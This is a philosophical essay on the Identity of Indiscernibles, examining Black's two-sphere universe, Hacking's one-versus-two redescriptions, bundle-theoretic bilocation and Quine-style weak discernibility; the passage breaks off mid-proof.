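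K next imagines a bodiless observer who sees two drops. L answers, flippantly, that this is a universe with one drop and a soul that sees double. K then supposes that each drop reflects the other, so that every drop has a picture of a drop on its surface. L says that every drop has a picture of itself. L has now proposed a different law of reflection, which goes beyond leaving disputed statements off a list.

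### Borrowing our laws of nature

K responds by filling the universe with light and with aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. According to the optics of that time, an image on one drop could come only from light that had left the other. L replies that laws of nature describe what happens or would happen and don't exist apart from it, so K can't simply announce that ours hold in a universe of water and light.

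So K supposes that history went on as it did until 1860, when everything vanished except two drops, and argues that the laws of 1859 would still hold. L answers with a dilemma. If the drops are related to earlier things, such as the eggs that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell had for breakfast just before the end, each drop is related to them differently, which makes the drops discernible. If the drops have no connection with anything earlier, there is no reason to apply the earlier laws to them.

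This overlooks a third possibility, that the drops have a symmetrical history. B's universe of duplicates would contain two Maxwells eating two breakfasts. If everything then vanished except a matching pair of drops, both would be related to the past in exactly the same way, and there would be good reason to think the old laws still held. L would have to say that the whole earlier history had happened only once. L would probably accept this, but it means rewriting the laws of a rich universe, which is harder than refusing to apply them to a nearly empty one.

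Hacking thinks the history of physics supports L's general point, that we can't work out the spatial relations between things without deciding what laws they obey. Newton argued that if a bucket of water were alone in the universe and began to spin, the water would climb the sides, so spinning would differ from resting even with nothing else to spin relative to. Ernst Mach objected that this imposes the laws of our universe on an imaginary one, where different laws could explain the shape of the water.

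Another example is Sydney Shoemaker's imagined world of three regions that can observe one another. One region freezes solid every three years, say, another every four and the third every five. The inhabitants confirm this pattern repeatedly, except that every sixty years, when all three regions are due to freeze, nobody sees a freeze. The simplest explanation is that everything froze and a year passed in which nothing happened. But anyone who thinks time without events is absurd can adopt more complicated laws, on which the regions skip the freeze every sixtieth year.

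In a companion paper, *A Leibnizian Space*, Hacking (1975) shows how the points of space might be constructed from the perceptions of monads, the mind-like things that Leibniz took to be the basis of reality. He finds that the laws of nature have to be constructed at the same time, along with a measure of how simple they are. The Identity of Indiscernibles, applied to space, then follows automatically. On this account of Leibniz, the same monads can fit several combinations of space and laws, and the actual space is the one with the simplest laws.

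This is a problem for L, because the simplest laws might be K's. If simplicity determines which space is actual, it could also determine that there are two drops. L therefore needs to show that the laws of the one-drop universe are no more complicated than those of the two-drop universe, not just that they can be written down.

### A quarter of a chessboard

P. F. Strawson described a universe consisting of a chessboard whose squares perceive one another. If you turn a chessboard halfway round, it looks the same, so every square has a twin with exactly the same view. L suggests that there is only half a board, whose squares perceive things as if a mirror stood along the diagonal. The half-board is still symmetrical, so L cuts it again along the other diagonal. This leaves a triangle with one edge of the board as its base and the board's centre as its tip. The triangle contains twelve whole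 squares and eight half-squares, and L can stop cutting because the colours on its left and right don't match.

Hacking says it is a matter of taste whether we describe a whole board with one set of laws of perception or a quarter of a board with another. The same statements are true in both descriptions, except those about the number of squares. He is inclined to think Strawson's laws are simpler, but says the difference is small. He also warns against choosing the whole board on the grounds that it is richer, since repetition doesn't make a universe richer.

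K also uses the example of a pair of gloves. In a universe with a matching pair, every glove has a mirror image that it can't be turned to fit, and this seems false of a universe with a single glove. L replies that a glove is left-handed or right-handed only relative to a set of spatial relations, so a glove alone in the universe is neither. K can't prove that the relations exist by assuming that there are two gloves.

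K does better with a collision. Two drops move towards each other, touch, form a figure eight and merge into one big drop. L can easily describe what comes before and after, but has to account for the figure eight in between. L says that a single drop suddenly divides, in what Hacking calls an "instantaneous meiosis", and that the resulting eight then becomes round. K then supposes that the drops are green paint with a red film on them, and works out from our fluid dynamics where all the paint will end up. Hacking thinks that L can reconstruct this too. L's fluid dynamics will be no less simple than ours, and will look strange to us only because we are used to collisions.

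That is hard to believe. K's final drop contains twice as much paint as either of the original drops. L starts with one drop and ends with the same big drop as K, so on L's account half of the paint must come into existence when the drop divides. One can write a law under which this happens, but K doesn't need one, because on K's account the amount of paint never changes. Hacking himself mentions that the question of why the drop divided just then would embarrass Leibniz, who thought that everything has a reason. K can answer that two drops finally ran into each other, but Hacking gives L no answer.

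### Four sounds in circular time

Ayer had imagined a universe containing nothing but a series of sounds, A B C D A B C D and so on, at equal intervals and with no first or last sound. Any two of the A's seem indiscernible, because each comes just after a D and just before a B and has infinitely many sounds on either side.

L asks whether there is more than one A. K protests that if there were only four sounds, one of them would have to be the first, and in Ayer's universe none of them is. L replies that nothing in this universe guarantees that time runs in a line. If time is a circle, D comes before A, A before B, B before C, and C before that same D. Hacking adds that we could give the sounds memories to establish which comes before which.

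This is L's most successful case. L doesn't need a strange law like the one that made paint appear, because the same sounds follow each other at the same intervals in both descriptions, and no sound is first in either. L does have to give up part of the usual meaning of "before", because if we keep going around a circle, every sound comes both before and after every sound, including itself. But L can still say which sound comes next, and it isn't clear that Ayer's universe needs more order than that.

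### What the cases are supposed to prove

It is easy to misstate Hacking's conclusion, because it has two halves. Let $w$ be any possible universe of things in space and time, and let $d$ be any description. Write $T(d,w)$ for "$d$ is a correct description of $w$" and $P(d)$ for "$d$ is in keeping with the Identity of Indiscernibles". Hacking's claims are then

$$\forall w\,\exists d\,\big[T(d,w)\wedge P(d)\big]\quad\text{and}\quad\exists w\,\exists d\,\big[T(d,w)\wedge\neg P(d)\big].$$

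In words, every such universe has a correct description that respects the principle, and some also have a correct description that violates it. To refute the principle by imagining a universe, we would need one that we *had* to describe in violation of it, and by the first claim there is none. To establish it in this way, we would need to know that no correct description violates it, but by the second claim some do. So we can't settle the question by imagining universes of spheres, drops or sounds.

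Hacking thinks the question might be settled by work on the logic of number and identity, such as the dispute between Russell and Wittgenstein over how to define identity. His argument also leaves room for looking at real physics. French (1989), in *Why the principle of the identity of indiscernibles is not contingently true*, examined classical and quantum physics and concluded that the principle is at best doubtful even in the actual world.

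The first half of the conclusion is about every possible universe in space and time, but Hacking supports it with a handful of examples. The obvious general recipe is to count things as one whenever a symmetry of the universe exchanges them, but Hacking doesn't prove that this always gives a coherent space with workable laws. He writes that whatever God creates, "we are clever enough to describe it" in keeping with the principle. This is a prediction about the next example, and it has some force because L has found an answer to everything so far, although not always a very good one.

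Hacking also takes the unusual view that the principle is a rule about how to describe possible universes, rather than a truth within each of them. His reason is that it differs from a law of logic, which holds in every possible universe. We couldn't say what a universe that broke a law of logic would be like, but we could describe two indiscernible drops, even though Leibniz would not. Hacking thinks Leibniz based this rule on the Principle of Sufficient Reason and did not believe it could be proved by logic in a finite number of steps.

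There are two ways to understand the claim that both descriptions are correct. The current Stanford Encyclopedia entry takes Hacking to mean that imagining Black's universe leaves open whether it contains two spheres or one sphere at a distance from itself. On that reading, B could reply, "I meant the one with two." Adams takes Hacking to make the stronger claim that both descriptions are true of the same possible reality, so there is no fact about how many things it contains. If so, B is only choosing how to describe that reality by insisting on two spheres. Hacking's remarks about the chessboard fit this stronger reading, and he needs it to answer someone who simply stipulates the number.

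The Stanford entry also reports Calosi and Varzi's objection, in *Back to Black* (2014), that redescribing the two spheres as one sphere in two places adds nothing to simply denying that there can be indiscernible things. This is a serious objection to the claim that there is really only one sphere. It has less force against Hacking as Adams reads him, because on that reading Hacking accepts the two-sphere description.

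### Adams's globe in curved space

Adams thinks that L's best point is about circular time, and that Hacking could have made the same point about space. If space curves back on itself, a thing can be at a distance from itself, so distance no longer proves that there are two things. As Adams states the argument on Hacking's behalf, the most that God could create of Black's universe is an iron globe, with certain internal qualities, that can be reached by travelling two diameters in a straight line from an iron globe with those same qualities. We can describe this as two globes in Euclidean space, or as one globe in a space so tightly curved that the journey ends where it began. Both descriptions are of the same possible reality.

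This argument is in some ways better than the one about drops. L can now say that the collision happened when it did because the journey around space had been getting shorter and the drop eventually met itself. It is still unclear whether any closed space would reproduce the rest of the collision. L also no longer needs a special law of reflection to explain why drops have pictures of themselves, because light can leave a drop, go around space and come back.

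Adams notes that the idea was already in Black's dialogue. After the remark about the man who walks towards the "mirror", A adds that the inhabitants would need a different geometry from ours, but that this would be preferable to "the logician's nightmare of the reduplicated universe". B never answers the point about geometry. A goes further than Hacking, though, because A thinks the description without duplicates is the sensible one, while Hacking allows both.

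Adams offers two replies. The first is that we can get two globes without absolute space if we suppose that some facts about distance and straightness are basic. If it is a basic fact that one globe lies along a *Euclidean* straight line from another just like it, there are two globes in reality and not just in a description. This assumes that the geometry of a universe doesn't depend on what laws best explain the behaviour of objects or on how many objects there are. Adams admits that he is inclined to reject this assumption, though only on intuitive grounds.

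Hacking's defender can add that the reply needs more than straight lines, because some closed spaces are flat everywhere. A traveller in one of these can follow a perfectly straight path and still come back to the start. Adams would therefore have to make it basic that the path *doesn't* come back. But if places depend on the objects in them, as Leibniz thought, then whether the traveller has come back to the same place depends on whether this is the same globe. So the first reply works only if we have already settled how many globes there are.

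Adams's second reply is to settle the question by the most obvious difference between the two descriptions, which is that one has two globes and the other has only one. Adams finds it extremely plausible that this is a real difference, with nothing more basic behind it. People who already think distinctness is basic in this way have no reason to be moved by Hacking's examples. Adams uses the case of our doubles on the other globe to strengthen the intuition that it surely means something to say that this globe is not that one.

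The defender can grant that "This is not that" means something. On the one-globe description, an inhabitant who points into the sky and says "that globe" is pointing, the long way round, at the ground under her own feet, so the sentence is false but meaningful. The defender can still deny that its truth or falsity is a further fact about the universe, using the rule that Spekkens finds in Leibniz to treat two cases as one if no observation could tell them apart.

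The two sides are fairly evenly matched, since the defender has a rule with a good record in physics and Adams has a strong intuition about counting. But anyone who follows the rule has to say what reality is like if both descriptions fit it. Adams makes a reasonable attempt on Hacking's behalf when he says that there is a globe that one can reach from a globe. On this account we can't go on to ask whether the second globe is the first, and many people will feel that there must be an answer.

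### If one sphere turned to gold

A critic of Hacking might argue that the two universes differ in what could have happened, even if they match in everything that actually happens. If there were two iron spheres and one had turned to gold, there would still have been an iron sphere two miles away. If there were only one sphere and it had turned to gold, a traveller who went two miles from it would have arrived at a gold sphere.

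The defender might ask what could possibly turn just one of the spheres to gold. Even God is related to both of them in the same way. But chance could do it. Suppose that each sphere contains a single radioactive atom, which has an even chance of decaying in the next hour, and that the universe lasts for exactly an hour and neither atom decays. The spheres never actually differ, but they might have. If there are two independent atoms, the chances are:

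$$\text{both decay: } \tfrac14,\qquad \text{neither decays: } \tfrac14,\qquad \text{exactly one decays: } \tfrac12.$$

L can match these numbers. On L's account, there is one sphere with one atom, which has a 1/4 chance of decaying and a 1/4 chance of not decaying. The remaining 1/2 is the chance that the sphere divides into two, one with a decayed atom and one without. L used the same trick for the collision, and it has a similar drawback. K can explain the 1/4 as half of a half, while L just has to accept it.

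The same answer works for gold. On the one-sphere description, if a universe has a gold sphere two miles from an iron one, then the original sphere has divided or God has made another. Both sides agree on what such a universe would be like. They disagree about whether it comes about by changing one sphere and leaving the other alone, which depends on how many spheres there were to begin with. So the defender can say that the critic is begging the question, as K did with the ten diameters.

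But L said earlier that laws of nature describe what happens *or what would happen*. If there are facts about what would happen that don't depend on how we describe things, they may well include one about what would happen if a sphere turned to gold. The defender has to say that such facts also vary with the description. That's consistent, but it makes a great deal depend on the description, and someone who takes these facts as basic has a principled reason to say that there are two spheres.

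Forrest's entry gives a related objection, which he traces to Adams. In a line of equally spaced, matching spheres, one has a scratch. If the spheres would have been a single sphere without the scratch, then space would also have had a different shape without it, and it is very odd to think that a scratch could affect the shape of space.

Someone who believes that indiscernible things are always one thing may have to accept this. Hacking's defender doesn't, because on his view the scratch makes no difference to the shape of space. It only rules out describing the spheres as one. Without the scratch, we could describe them either as one sphere or as a line of many. It is still odd that the spheres stop having a definite number when the scratch is polished out, but it is less odd than a scratch that changes the shape of space.

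Forrest also argues that redescription goes too far when there are three matching spheres in a row. Once we treat the two outer spheres as one, that sphere and the middle one are alike, so we have to treat them as one too, although the middle sphere was clearly different at the start. This would follow if L bent the row into a loop. L shouldn't do so, because it would break L's promise to preserve every undisputed general truth, such as that only some spheres have a neighbour on both sides. L would do better to cut the row in half through the middle sphere, as with the chessboard. The outer spheres would then become one sphere, and the middle one would remain different from it.

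### Einstein's two cases

In *Hacking Away at the Identity of Indiscernibles* (1995), French brings Einstein's principle of equivalence into the discussion of Hacking's possible worlds. The principle concerns a real case in physics where two descriptions fit the same facts. If you feel your feet pressed to the floor of a closed box, the box could be standing in a uniform gravitational field or accelerating through empty space. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Structuralism in Physics*, Einstein took our inability to tell these cases apart as a sign that they are the same case. Samaroo, in *The Principle of Equivalence as a Criterion of Identity*, likewise treats the principle as a standard for when two things count as one.

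The comparison with Einstein helps Hacking less than it first seems to. Before Einstein, physicists treated standing in a gravitational field and accelerating through empty space as two different situations, just as we now treat one sphere and two spheres as different. But the cases differ in two important ways. First, real gravitational fields are not perfectly uniform. The Earth pulls everything towards its centre, so two balls dropped side by side in a large enough box will drift slightly closer together, which doesn't happen in a box accelerating through empty space. Second, Einstein went on to produce a new theory of gravity, which gave physicists a reason to accept that the two situations were the same.

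The defender has a good answer to the first point. Hacking, too, needs only the perfect case, because an imperfection in one sphere would make the spheres discernible, and nobody disputes that discernible spheres are two. The second point is harder to answer. We accept Einstein's identification partly because of everything else his theory explains, and a universe of two spheres contains nothing else to explain. The defender can say that this is what Hacking means by the poverty of such examples, namely that they don't contain enough to favour one set of laws over another. But then the defender can't also use Einstein's success as a reason to think that there is no fact about the number of spheres.

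### Putnam's extra objects

Hilary Putnam also argued that the number of objects depends on how we choose to talk. In *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987), he imagines a world with three individuals, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and asks how many objects it contains. One logician says three. Another, who thinks any objects together make up a further object, says seven, because the three pairs and the sum of all three individuals also count as objects. Putnam thinks both are right, each in their own language, and that it makes no sense to ask which of them has the real number.

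In Black's universe, the first logician counts two objects, and the second counts three by including the spheres' sum. But they agree that there are exactly two *spheres*, because the sum isn't spherical. Putnam's logicians use "object" differently, and once we notice this, each can easily translate what the other says. K and L, however, both use "drop" in its ordinary sense and still disagree about how many drops there are. One can therefore accept Putnam's claim about objects and reject Hacking's claim about spheres.

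Putnam gives an example closer to Hacking's in the London Review of Books, in a review of Hacking's later book *Representing and Intervening*. Einstein explained gravity by the curvature of space-time, but a well-known textbook by the physicist Steven Weinberg presents the same theory without any curvature, as a field carried by particles. Putnam supposes that we can translate everything in either version into the other. We would then give quite different accounts of what causes gravity, depending on which version we used. Here the choice of language affects the geometry, as Adams's version of the argument also requires. But a translation between one sphere and two would also have to turn "the same sphere again" into "another sphere just like it" wherever a traveller arrives.

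## One sphere in two places, or one scattered object

If one sphere could be in two places at once, a traveller could leave it, go two miles and arrive at the same sphere, even if space were not curved. In *The Bundle Theory of Substance and the Identity of Indiscernibles*, O'Leary-Hawthorne (1995) argues that this is what Black described, provided that we accept the bundle theory of what things are.

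The theory starts from universals, which are qualities that different things can literally share. Redness can be wholly present in a painting and, at the same time, wholly present in a cup. According to the bundle theory, a thing is nothing more than the universals it has, bundled together, with no underlying stuff to hold them. Curtis (2014), in *The Rumble in the Bundle*, explains how the usual version of the theory leads to the Identity of Indiscernibles:

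1. A thing's constituents are exactly the universals that it has.
2. No two things have exactly the same constituents.
3. So no two things have exactly the same universals.

Many philosophers therefore thought that Black's spheres refuted the bundle theory. O'Leary-Hawthorne replies that if each of the sphere's universals can be in two places, the whole bundle can be too. Black's universe then contains one bundle that is two miles from itself. A bundle theorist can agree with B that such a universe is possible and say that B's only mistake was describing it as containing two spheres.

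Hacking thinks both counts are correct, whereas on this view only the count of one is. His complaint about simply asserting that there are two drops would apply equally to simply asserting that there is one. But a bundle theorist has an argument for counting one, which is as strong as the bundle theory itself.

In 1997 William Vallicella objected that what is true of universals need not be true of bundles of them, just as atoms are invisible but the human bodies made of them are not. He argued that a universal can be in several places because it can have several instances, but nothing is an instance of a sphere. Morganti replies in *Bundles, Individuation and Indiscernibility* that the sphere doesn't need instances to be in two places. If two universals can each be in both places, they can be together in both places, and that is enough for the bundle to be in both.

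This shows that the same universals are together in both places, which B could accept. Concluding that there is only one sphere requires the second premise, and even then a bundle theorist could say that B's universe is impossible. In *Bundle Theory and the Identity of Indiscernibles* (Swenson and Rettler 2019), another continuation of the dialogue, B ends by pointing out that the bilocation of material objects is an extra claim, and an implausible one unless the object is a time traveller visiting its earlier self. *The Location of Properties* argues that properties are not multiply located, so it rejects the starting point too.

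### Could one electron have gone two ways?

In 1997, Dean Zimmerman continued the dialogue between A and B, with A now believing in the bilocated sphere. B asks A to imagine an electron on each side of a symmetrical universe whose laws leave some of the electrons' behavior to chance. The electrons never actually differ, but one could have swerved while the other went straight, which seems impossible if they are the same electron.

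A answers with David Lewis's counterpart theory. In this theory, what could have happened to a thing depends on what happens to its counterparts, the things in other possible universes that resemble it closely enough. A thing can have two counterparts in one universe. According to A, "the electrons could have diverged" is true because our one electron has two counterparts in some possible universe, and only one of them swerves.

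B says that this shows only that one electron could have been two, not that the electron on this side could have swerved while the electron on that side did not. If "they" are one thing, "they" have the same counterparts. Zimmerman's A concedes and goes back to denying that the universe is possible.

Curtis thinks that A gave in too soon, and this seems right. If there are two electrons, as B believes, they are exactly alike, so anything that resembles one resembles the other just as much. If counterparts depend on resemblance, B's two electrons also share the same counterparts. B can't even say that one electron could have swerved and the other couldn't have, because that difference would make them discernible. Both sides need only a universe with two counterparts, which Curtis calls Swerve and Steady.

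Curtis argues that Steady need not be the only counterpart of the original electron, even though the original never swerves, because not every difference matters. For example, if you have gum on your shoe, a duplicate of you without the gum could still be your counterpart.

Someone who believes in thisnesses will object that there are two possibilities, one in which Castor swerves and one in which Pollux does, and that A's account allows only one. But A doesn't believe in thisnesses, and B's original objection was supposed to work without them.

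Swenson and Rettler try to preserve the wording of B's claim too. Lewis imagined that the Great Western Railway consisted of exactly a certain stretch of track. The railway could have been longer, but that stretch of track could not have been. "The railway" and "that stretch of track" name the same thing but bring different counterparts to mind. B objects that "the one" and "the other" don't favour different counterparts in this way. A appeals to another idea of Lewis's, that we tend to interpret claims about what is possible so that they come out true. That makes B's claim true rather too easily, and A would do better to rely on Curtis's reply.

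### Ten million stars or twenty

Swenson and Rettler take a harder case from Christopher Hughes, in which a universe contains two matching groups of ten million stars each. A has to say that there are only ten million stars, each in two places. Now suppose everything is the same until a particle appears on one side and breaks the symmetry. The particle surely doesn't create ten million stars, so A says there were twenty million all along. The number of stars today can then depend on whether a particle appears a billion years from now. Adams's twins raised the same problem, since they seemed to be two people at 22 whatever they would dream at 27.

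A answers that things are spread out in time as roads are spread out in space. Just as two roads can share a stretch before they separate, two stars can share the part of their lives before the particle appears. Curtis makes a similar point about an amoeba that divides just before it dies. Many philosophers would say there were two amoebas from the start, sharing most of their lives, although there would have been only one if it had never divided.

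This is a respectable view of time, but it fits badly with the bundle theory. If a chair doesn't change for an hour, its first and second half-hours contain the same universals, so by the second premise they are the same half-hour. Swenson and Rettler's A suggests that a thing gets a new temporal part only when it changes. A sphere that never changes would then have no first half of its life.

### How much iron there is

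The bilocated sphere also makes it hard to say how much iron there is. Morganti asks whether a sphere that has a certain mass and is in two places really has only that mass. If we say it has twice as much, the same bundle seems to contain two conflicting masses. In 1998 O'Leary-Hawthorne and J. A. Cover distinguished strict counting, which gives one sphere, from ordinary counting, which counts a thing once for each place it is in. Morganti worries that physicists' measurements of mass would be ordinary in this sense, and so not strictly correct.

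Rodriguez-Pereyra makes a related objection by comparing a universe where the sphere is in two places with one where it is in three, at the corners of a triangle with two-mile sides. The sphere is two miles from itself in both universes, so this relation doesn't distinguish them. Appealing to a relation between three things doesn't help, because three things are all two miles apart if each is two miles from each of the others, and the one sphere, counted three times, meets this condition in both universes.

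Curtis replies that the universes have different symmetries. On paper, the arrangement with two places has two mirror lines at right angles, while the triangle has three mirror lines at 60 degrees. Curtis assumes that this difference carries over to planes of symmetry in space, but it doesn't. The triangle's plane is also a plane of symmetry, and it is at right angles to the other three. In the universe with two places, every plane that contains the line through both places is a plane of symmetry, and some of these planes meet at 60 degrees. So each universe has some planes of symmetry that meet at right angles and some that meet at 60 degrees, and these angles don't distinguish the two universes.

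A can point to a simpler difference. A traveller in the triangle universe can leave the sphere in either of two directions, 60 degrees apart, and reach a sphere after two miles. In the other universe, only one direction leads to a sphere after two miles.

### The drop and the ocean

In Calosi and Varzi's sequel, B replaces the spheres with molecules of water. If a universe contained nothing but indiscernible water molecules, A would have to say that it contained one molecule in many places. A drop and an ocean would then consist of one molecule each. A replies that the ocean still has more water in it, because its molecule is present in more places. This is reasonable, since anyone who believes in multiple location could measure amounts by counting places. But it means that we can no longer tell how much there is by counting things.

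B next supposes, as a simplification, that everything consists of seven kinds of particle: the six quarks and the electron. One universe has a single particle of each kind, each in a single place. The other is a rich universe like ours, with oceans and beetles. A at first agrees that each universe contains just seven particles, but later realises this is a mistake. The electrons in our universe are related to their surroundings in different ways, so they are discernible, and A can count them as many. B therefore stipulates instead that the rich universe contains only seven particles, each in a great many places.

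A would like to say that this universe differs from the sparse one because it has, for example, a charm quark at a distance from a charm quark. But in Black's dialogue, A said that a universe where everything has a twin is not "verifiably different" from one without the twins. The universe of twins also contains things at a distance from other things just like them, so B insists that A treat the two cases alike. A decides that there is no difference in either case. By A's own principle, the universe with seven particles in many places is then the same as the universe with seven particles in one place each, and a sphere in two places is no different from a sphere in one place. Calosi and Varzi's B concludes that bilocation has added nothing, and that A is still just denying that there can be two indiscernible things.

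This does follow from what A decides, but A should have decided the other way and taken back the old remark about the twins. One universe contains an iron sphere two miles from an iron sphere, while in the other no sphere is two miles from any sphere. We can state this difference in pure properties without saying how many spheres there are. If A accepts this difference, bilocation does add something, because A can agree that the universe B imagined is possible and disagree only about how many spheres it contains. Someone who just denies that there can be indiscernible things can't say this.

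B can still reply that everything A and B agree on fits two spheres equally well. Calosi and Varzi's A admits that B's description is coherent, and claims only that it can be coherently rejected. Without the bundle theory, A would have no reason to prefer one sphere to two, and would be close to agreeing with Hacking that there is no fact about how many spheres there are.

### A scattered object with no spheres in it

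Hawley (2009), in *Identity and Indiscernibility*, offers defenders of the principle a different way to count one object. According to Muller, Hawley wants us to begin with a description of Black's universe that doesn't immediately settle which things are identical or which are parts of which. This is rather like the list of truths from which Hacking's L leaves out the number of drops. Hacking thinks that no further fact is missing from the list, but Hawley's new defence adds the fact that a single scattered object with no parts fills both of the regions where we imagined spheres. This object isn't a sphere, so the universe contains one object and no spheres.

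This defence has some advantages over bilocation. The object has the mass that we would have given to the two spheres together, and nothing has to be at a distance from itself. Because the object has no parts, it also avoids a problem about halves. If we divide one of Black's spheres in half along the line that points to the other sphere, the halves are exactly alike and nothing else in the universe distinguishes them. They are as good a counterexample as the two spheres, and so are the halves of a single iron sphere alone in space. A believer in bilocation has to say that there is only one half, in two places.

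But B said that the spheres were made of chemically pure iron, and iron has atoms as parts. A defender would have to say that the object is made of something that only seems like iron. It's also unclear what happens if one region is slightly warmer than the other. If there are then two spheres, a tiny change in temperature has given the object parts. If there is still one object without parts, we need a reason not to say the same about any two things.

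Hawley doesn't find any defence of the principle entirely satisfactory, including the new one. One problem with bilocation concerns mass and shape, and Calosi and Varzi credit Hawley with inspiring their version of it. Adding a sphere to itself should give the same sphere, but what fills the two regions together isn't spherical and seems to have twice the mass. Hawley also thinks it is circular to explain why there are two spheres by citing the distance between them.

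### Two located spheres and one without a location

In *Mereological bundle theory and the identity of indiscernibles*, Shiver (2014) starts from L. A. Paul's version of the bundle theory, on which a thing's properties are literally parts of it. Shiver argues that any theory that explains as much as Paul's will imply the Identity of Indiscernibles, and so needs an answer to Black's two-sphere universe.

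According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, Shiver's answer is that each sphere has a location property among its parts. All its other pure properties together make up another sphere, which has no location and is part of both located spheres. So there are two located spheres, which differ in location, and one unlocated sphere. B is right to count two if we count only the located ones. Hacking would instead let us describe the same universe as having only one located sphere.

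Rodriguez-Pereyra had proposed something similar in 2004. On that proposal, one bundle is in two places, and each place also contains an *instance* of the bundle. The instances are what we ordinarily call spheres. They have the same universals, so Rodriguez-Pereyra gives up the second premise and accepts that indiscernible things can exist. Curtis objects that nothing seems to explain why the bundle can be in two places and an instance can't, since they have the same constituents. Morganti adds that the proposal simply assumes that the instances are distinct.

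Shiver's located spheres avoid both objections because they have different parts. But it is odd that something can be a mile across without being anywhere. The location properties are a more serious problem. If Castor's location property is being in one particular place, it is impure, and the spheres may still share all their pure properties. If it is a pure property, such as being two miles from a place that contains an iron sphere, then Pollux has it too. Shiver could say that each place has a basic quality of its own, like a colour found nowhere else. That would make the spheres discernible, but swapping them would then change a qualitative fact, and in the universe B described, a swap would change no such fact.

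## Two spheres told apart only by a relation: weak discernibility

Shiver tries to make the spheres discernible by giving each a part that the other lacks. A remarks instead that each sphere is at a distance from the other but not from itself, which requires no such parts. B dismisses this remark, but in 1976 the logician W. V. Quine described the kind of difference A was looking for. Philosophers of physics have since used it to argue that there are two spheres and that they are discernible.

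### Absolute, relative and weak

Quine sorted differences by the sentences it takes to express them. Take sentences with gaps in them, such as "x is spherical" or "x is earlier than y", and leave out any that contain a name or the word "identical", since these would bring back the trivial differences. Two things, $a$ and $b$, can then differ in three ways:

- They are absolutely discernible if some sentence with one gap is true of one and false of the other: $\varphi(a)\wedge\neg\varphi(b)$. Caulton and Butterfield (2011), in *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics*, give the example of a ball and a die, since only the ball is spherical.
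- They are relatively discernible if some sentence with two gaps is true of them in one order and false in the other: $\psi(a,b)\wedge\neg\psi(b,a)$. The moments of an empty Newtonian universe are all alike, but of any two, one is earlier than the other and not the other way round.
- They are weakly discernible if some relation holds between them in both directions and holds between neither of them and itself: $R(a,b)\wedge R(b,a)\wedge\neg R(a,a)\wedge\neg R(b,b)$. Castor is two miles from Pollux, Pollux is two miles from Castor, and neither is two miles from itself.

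(Quine had overlooked weak discernibility when he first drew distinctions of this sort in 1960.)

Each of these differences implies the next:

$$\text{absolutely discernible}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{relatively discernible}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{weakly discernible}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{distinct}.$$

If the ball is spherical and the die is not, then "x is spherical and y is not" is true of them in that order only, so they are relatively discernible. If $\psi$ is true of two things in one order only, then the relation "$\psi$ holds between x and y in just one order" holds between them in both orders and never between a thing and itself, so they are weakly discernible. And if $a$ has a relation to $b$ that it doesn't have to itself, then $a$ and $b$ are different things.

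None of these steps works in reverse. Castor and Pollux are weakly discernible but not relatively discernible. Swapping them changes nothing qualitative, so any sentence without names that is true of them in one order is also true of them in the other.

Caulton and Butterfield show that two things can differ even if a symmetry exchanges them. Suppose a universe contains just two things, each of which has a certain relation to the other but not to itself. Exchanging them leaves everything as it was, yet the relation makes them weakly discernible. Caulton and Butterfield prove that, where there are finitely many things, some symmetry carries one thing to another exactly when the two are *absolutely* indiscernible. So the swap shows that Castor and Pollux share all their pure properties, but it doesn't rule out every kind of difference between them.

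Muller calls a thing an individual if it is absolutely discernible from everything else, and a "relational" if only relations discern it from other things. A thing that differs from others only in how it is related to its surroundings can still be an individual. If a golden cube were nearer to Castor than to Pollux, the sentence "x is the sphere nearer to a golden cube" would be true only of Castor, and Castor would be an individual. In Black's universe, no sentence with one gap is true of one sphere and not the other, so both are relationals.

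### A definition of identity that counts two

Saunders (2003), in *Physics and Leibniz's Principles*, applied Quine's distinction to Black's spheres. He started from a definition of identity that the mathematicians David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had stated in 1934 and that Quine later defended. It works for any language with a finite list of basic predicates. Two things are identical, on this definition, if replacing one with the other never makes a difference to whether a basic predicate applies, whatever fills its remaining gaps. Suppose that the only predicates are $F$, for "is an iron sphere", and $D$, for "is two miles from". The definition is then

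$$x=y\;\leftrightarrow\;(Fx\leftrightarrow Fy)\wedge\forall z\,\big[(Dxz\leftrightarrow Dyz)\wedge(Dzx\leftrightarrow Dzy)\big].$$

Let $x$ be Castor and $y$ be Pollux. Both are iron spheres, so the first part is true. But $z$ can be anything, including Castor or Pollux. If $z$ is Castor, then $Dyz$ is true, because Pollux is two miles from Castor, and $Dxz$ is false, because Castor isn't two miles from itself. The right-hand side is therefore false, and by this definition there are two spheres. If we had asked only whether each sphere is two miles from *something*, we would have found no difference.

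Saunders doesn't object in general to taking identity as basic. His point is about physics, where we start with measurable properties and relations and have to work out what objects there are. There, he thinks, we should accept only as many objects as we need to draw the theory's distinctions. For Black's universe we need two, because there is a distance between the spheres. Adams, by contrast, thinks the distance is only evidence of a distinctness that doesn't depend on it.

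A common objection to the definition is that it makes identity depend on our vocabulary. If we deleted $D$ from the language, the definition would give us one sphere, but surely deleting a word can't change how many spheres there are. Saunders replies that if a theory's vocabulary gives the wrong number of objects, then either the theory is wrong or we shouldn't be interpreting it this way, and we can't assume either in advance. That seems reasonable in Black's case, because a language without $D$ would leave out the distance between the spheres, which is part of the universe B described.

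The definition also allows us to count higher than two. Muller discusses a worry, due to the philosopher Sun Demirli, that relations between pairs of things can't distinguish Black's universe from one with three spheres at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Muller's solution is to compare the masses of the spheres. But there is no need to weigh anything, because the sentence

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\exists z\,(Dxy\wedge Dyz\wedge Dxz)$$

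is true in the universe with the triangle and false in Black's, as long as nothing is two miles from itself.

### What names would add

Ladyman, Linnebo and Pettigrew (2012) proved in *Identity and Discernibility in Philosophy and Logic* that two things are weakly discernible in a language exactly when they are discernible in *any* way in the language we get by adding a name for every object. This theorem connects two of A's arguments that seem different, the remark about distance and the story about the traveller who names the spheres.

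Weak discernibility is enough because, if $R$ holds between $a$ and $b$ but not between $b$ and itself, we can name $b$ and form the sentence "x has $R$ to $b$", which is true of $a$ and false of $b$. An example is "x is two miles from Pollux".

The other half of the theorem is more surprising. Suppose that we can discern $a$ and $b$ only with the help of names. Then there is a sentence $\varphi(x,c_1,\ldots,c_n)$, with names $c_1$ to $c_n$ in it, that is true of $a$ and false of $b$. Replace the names with "some things":

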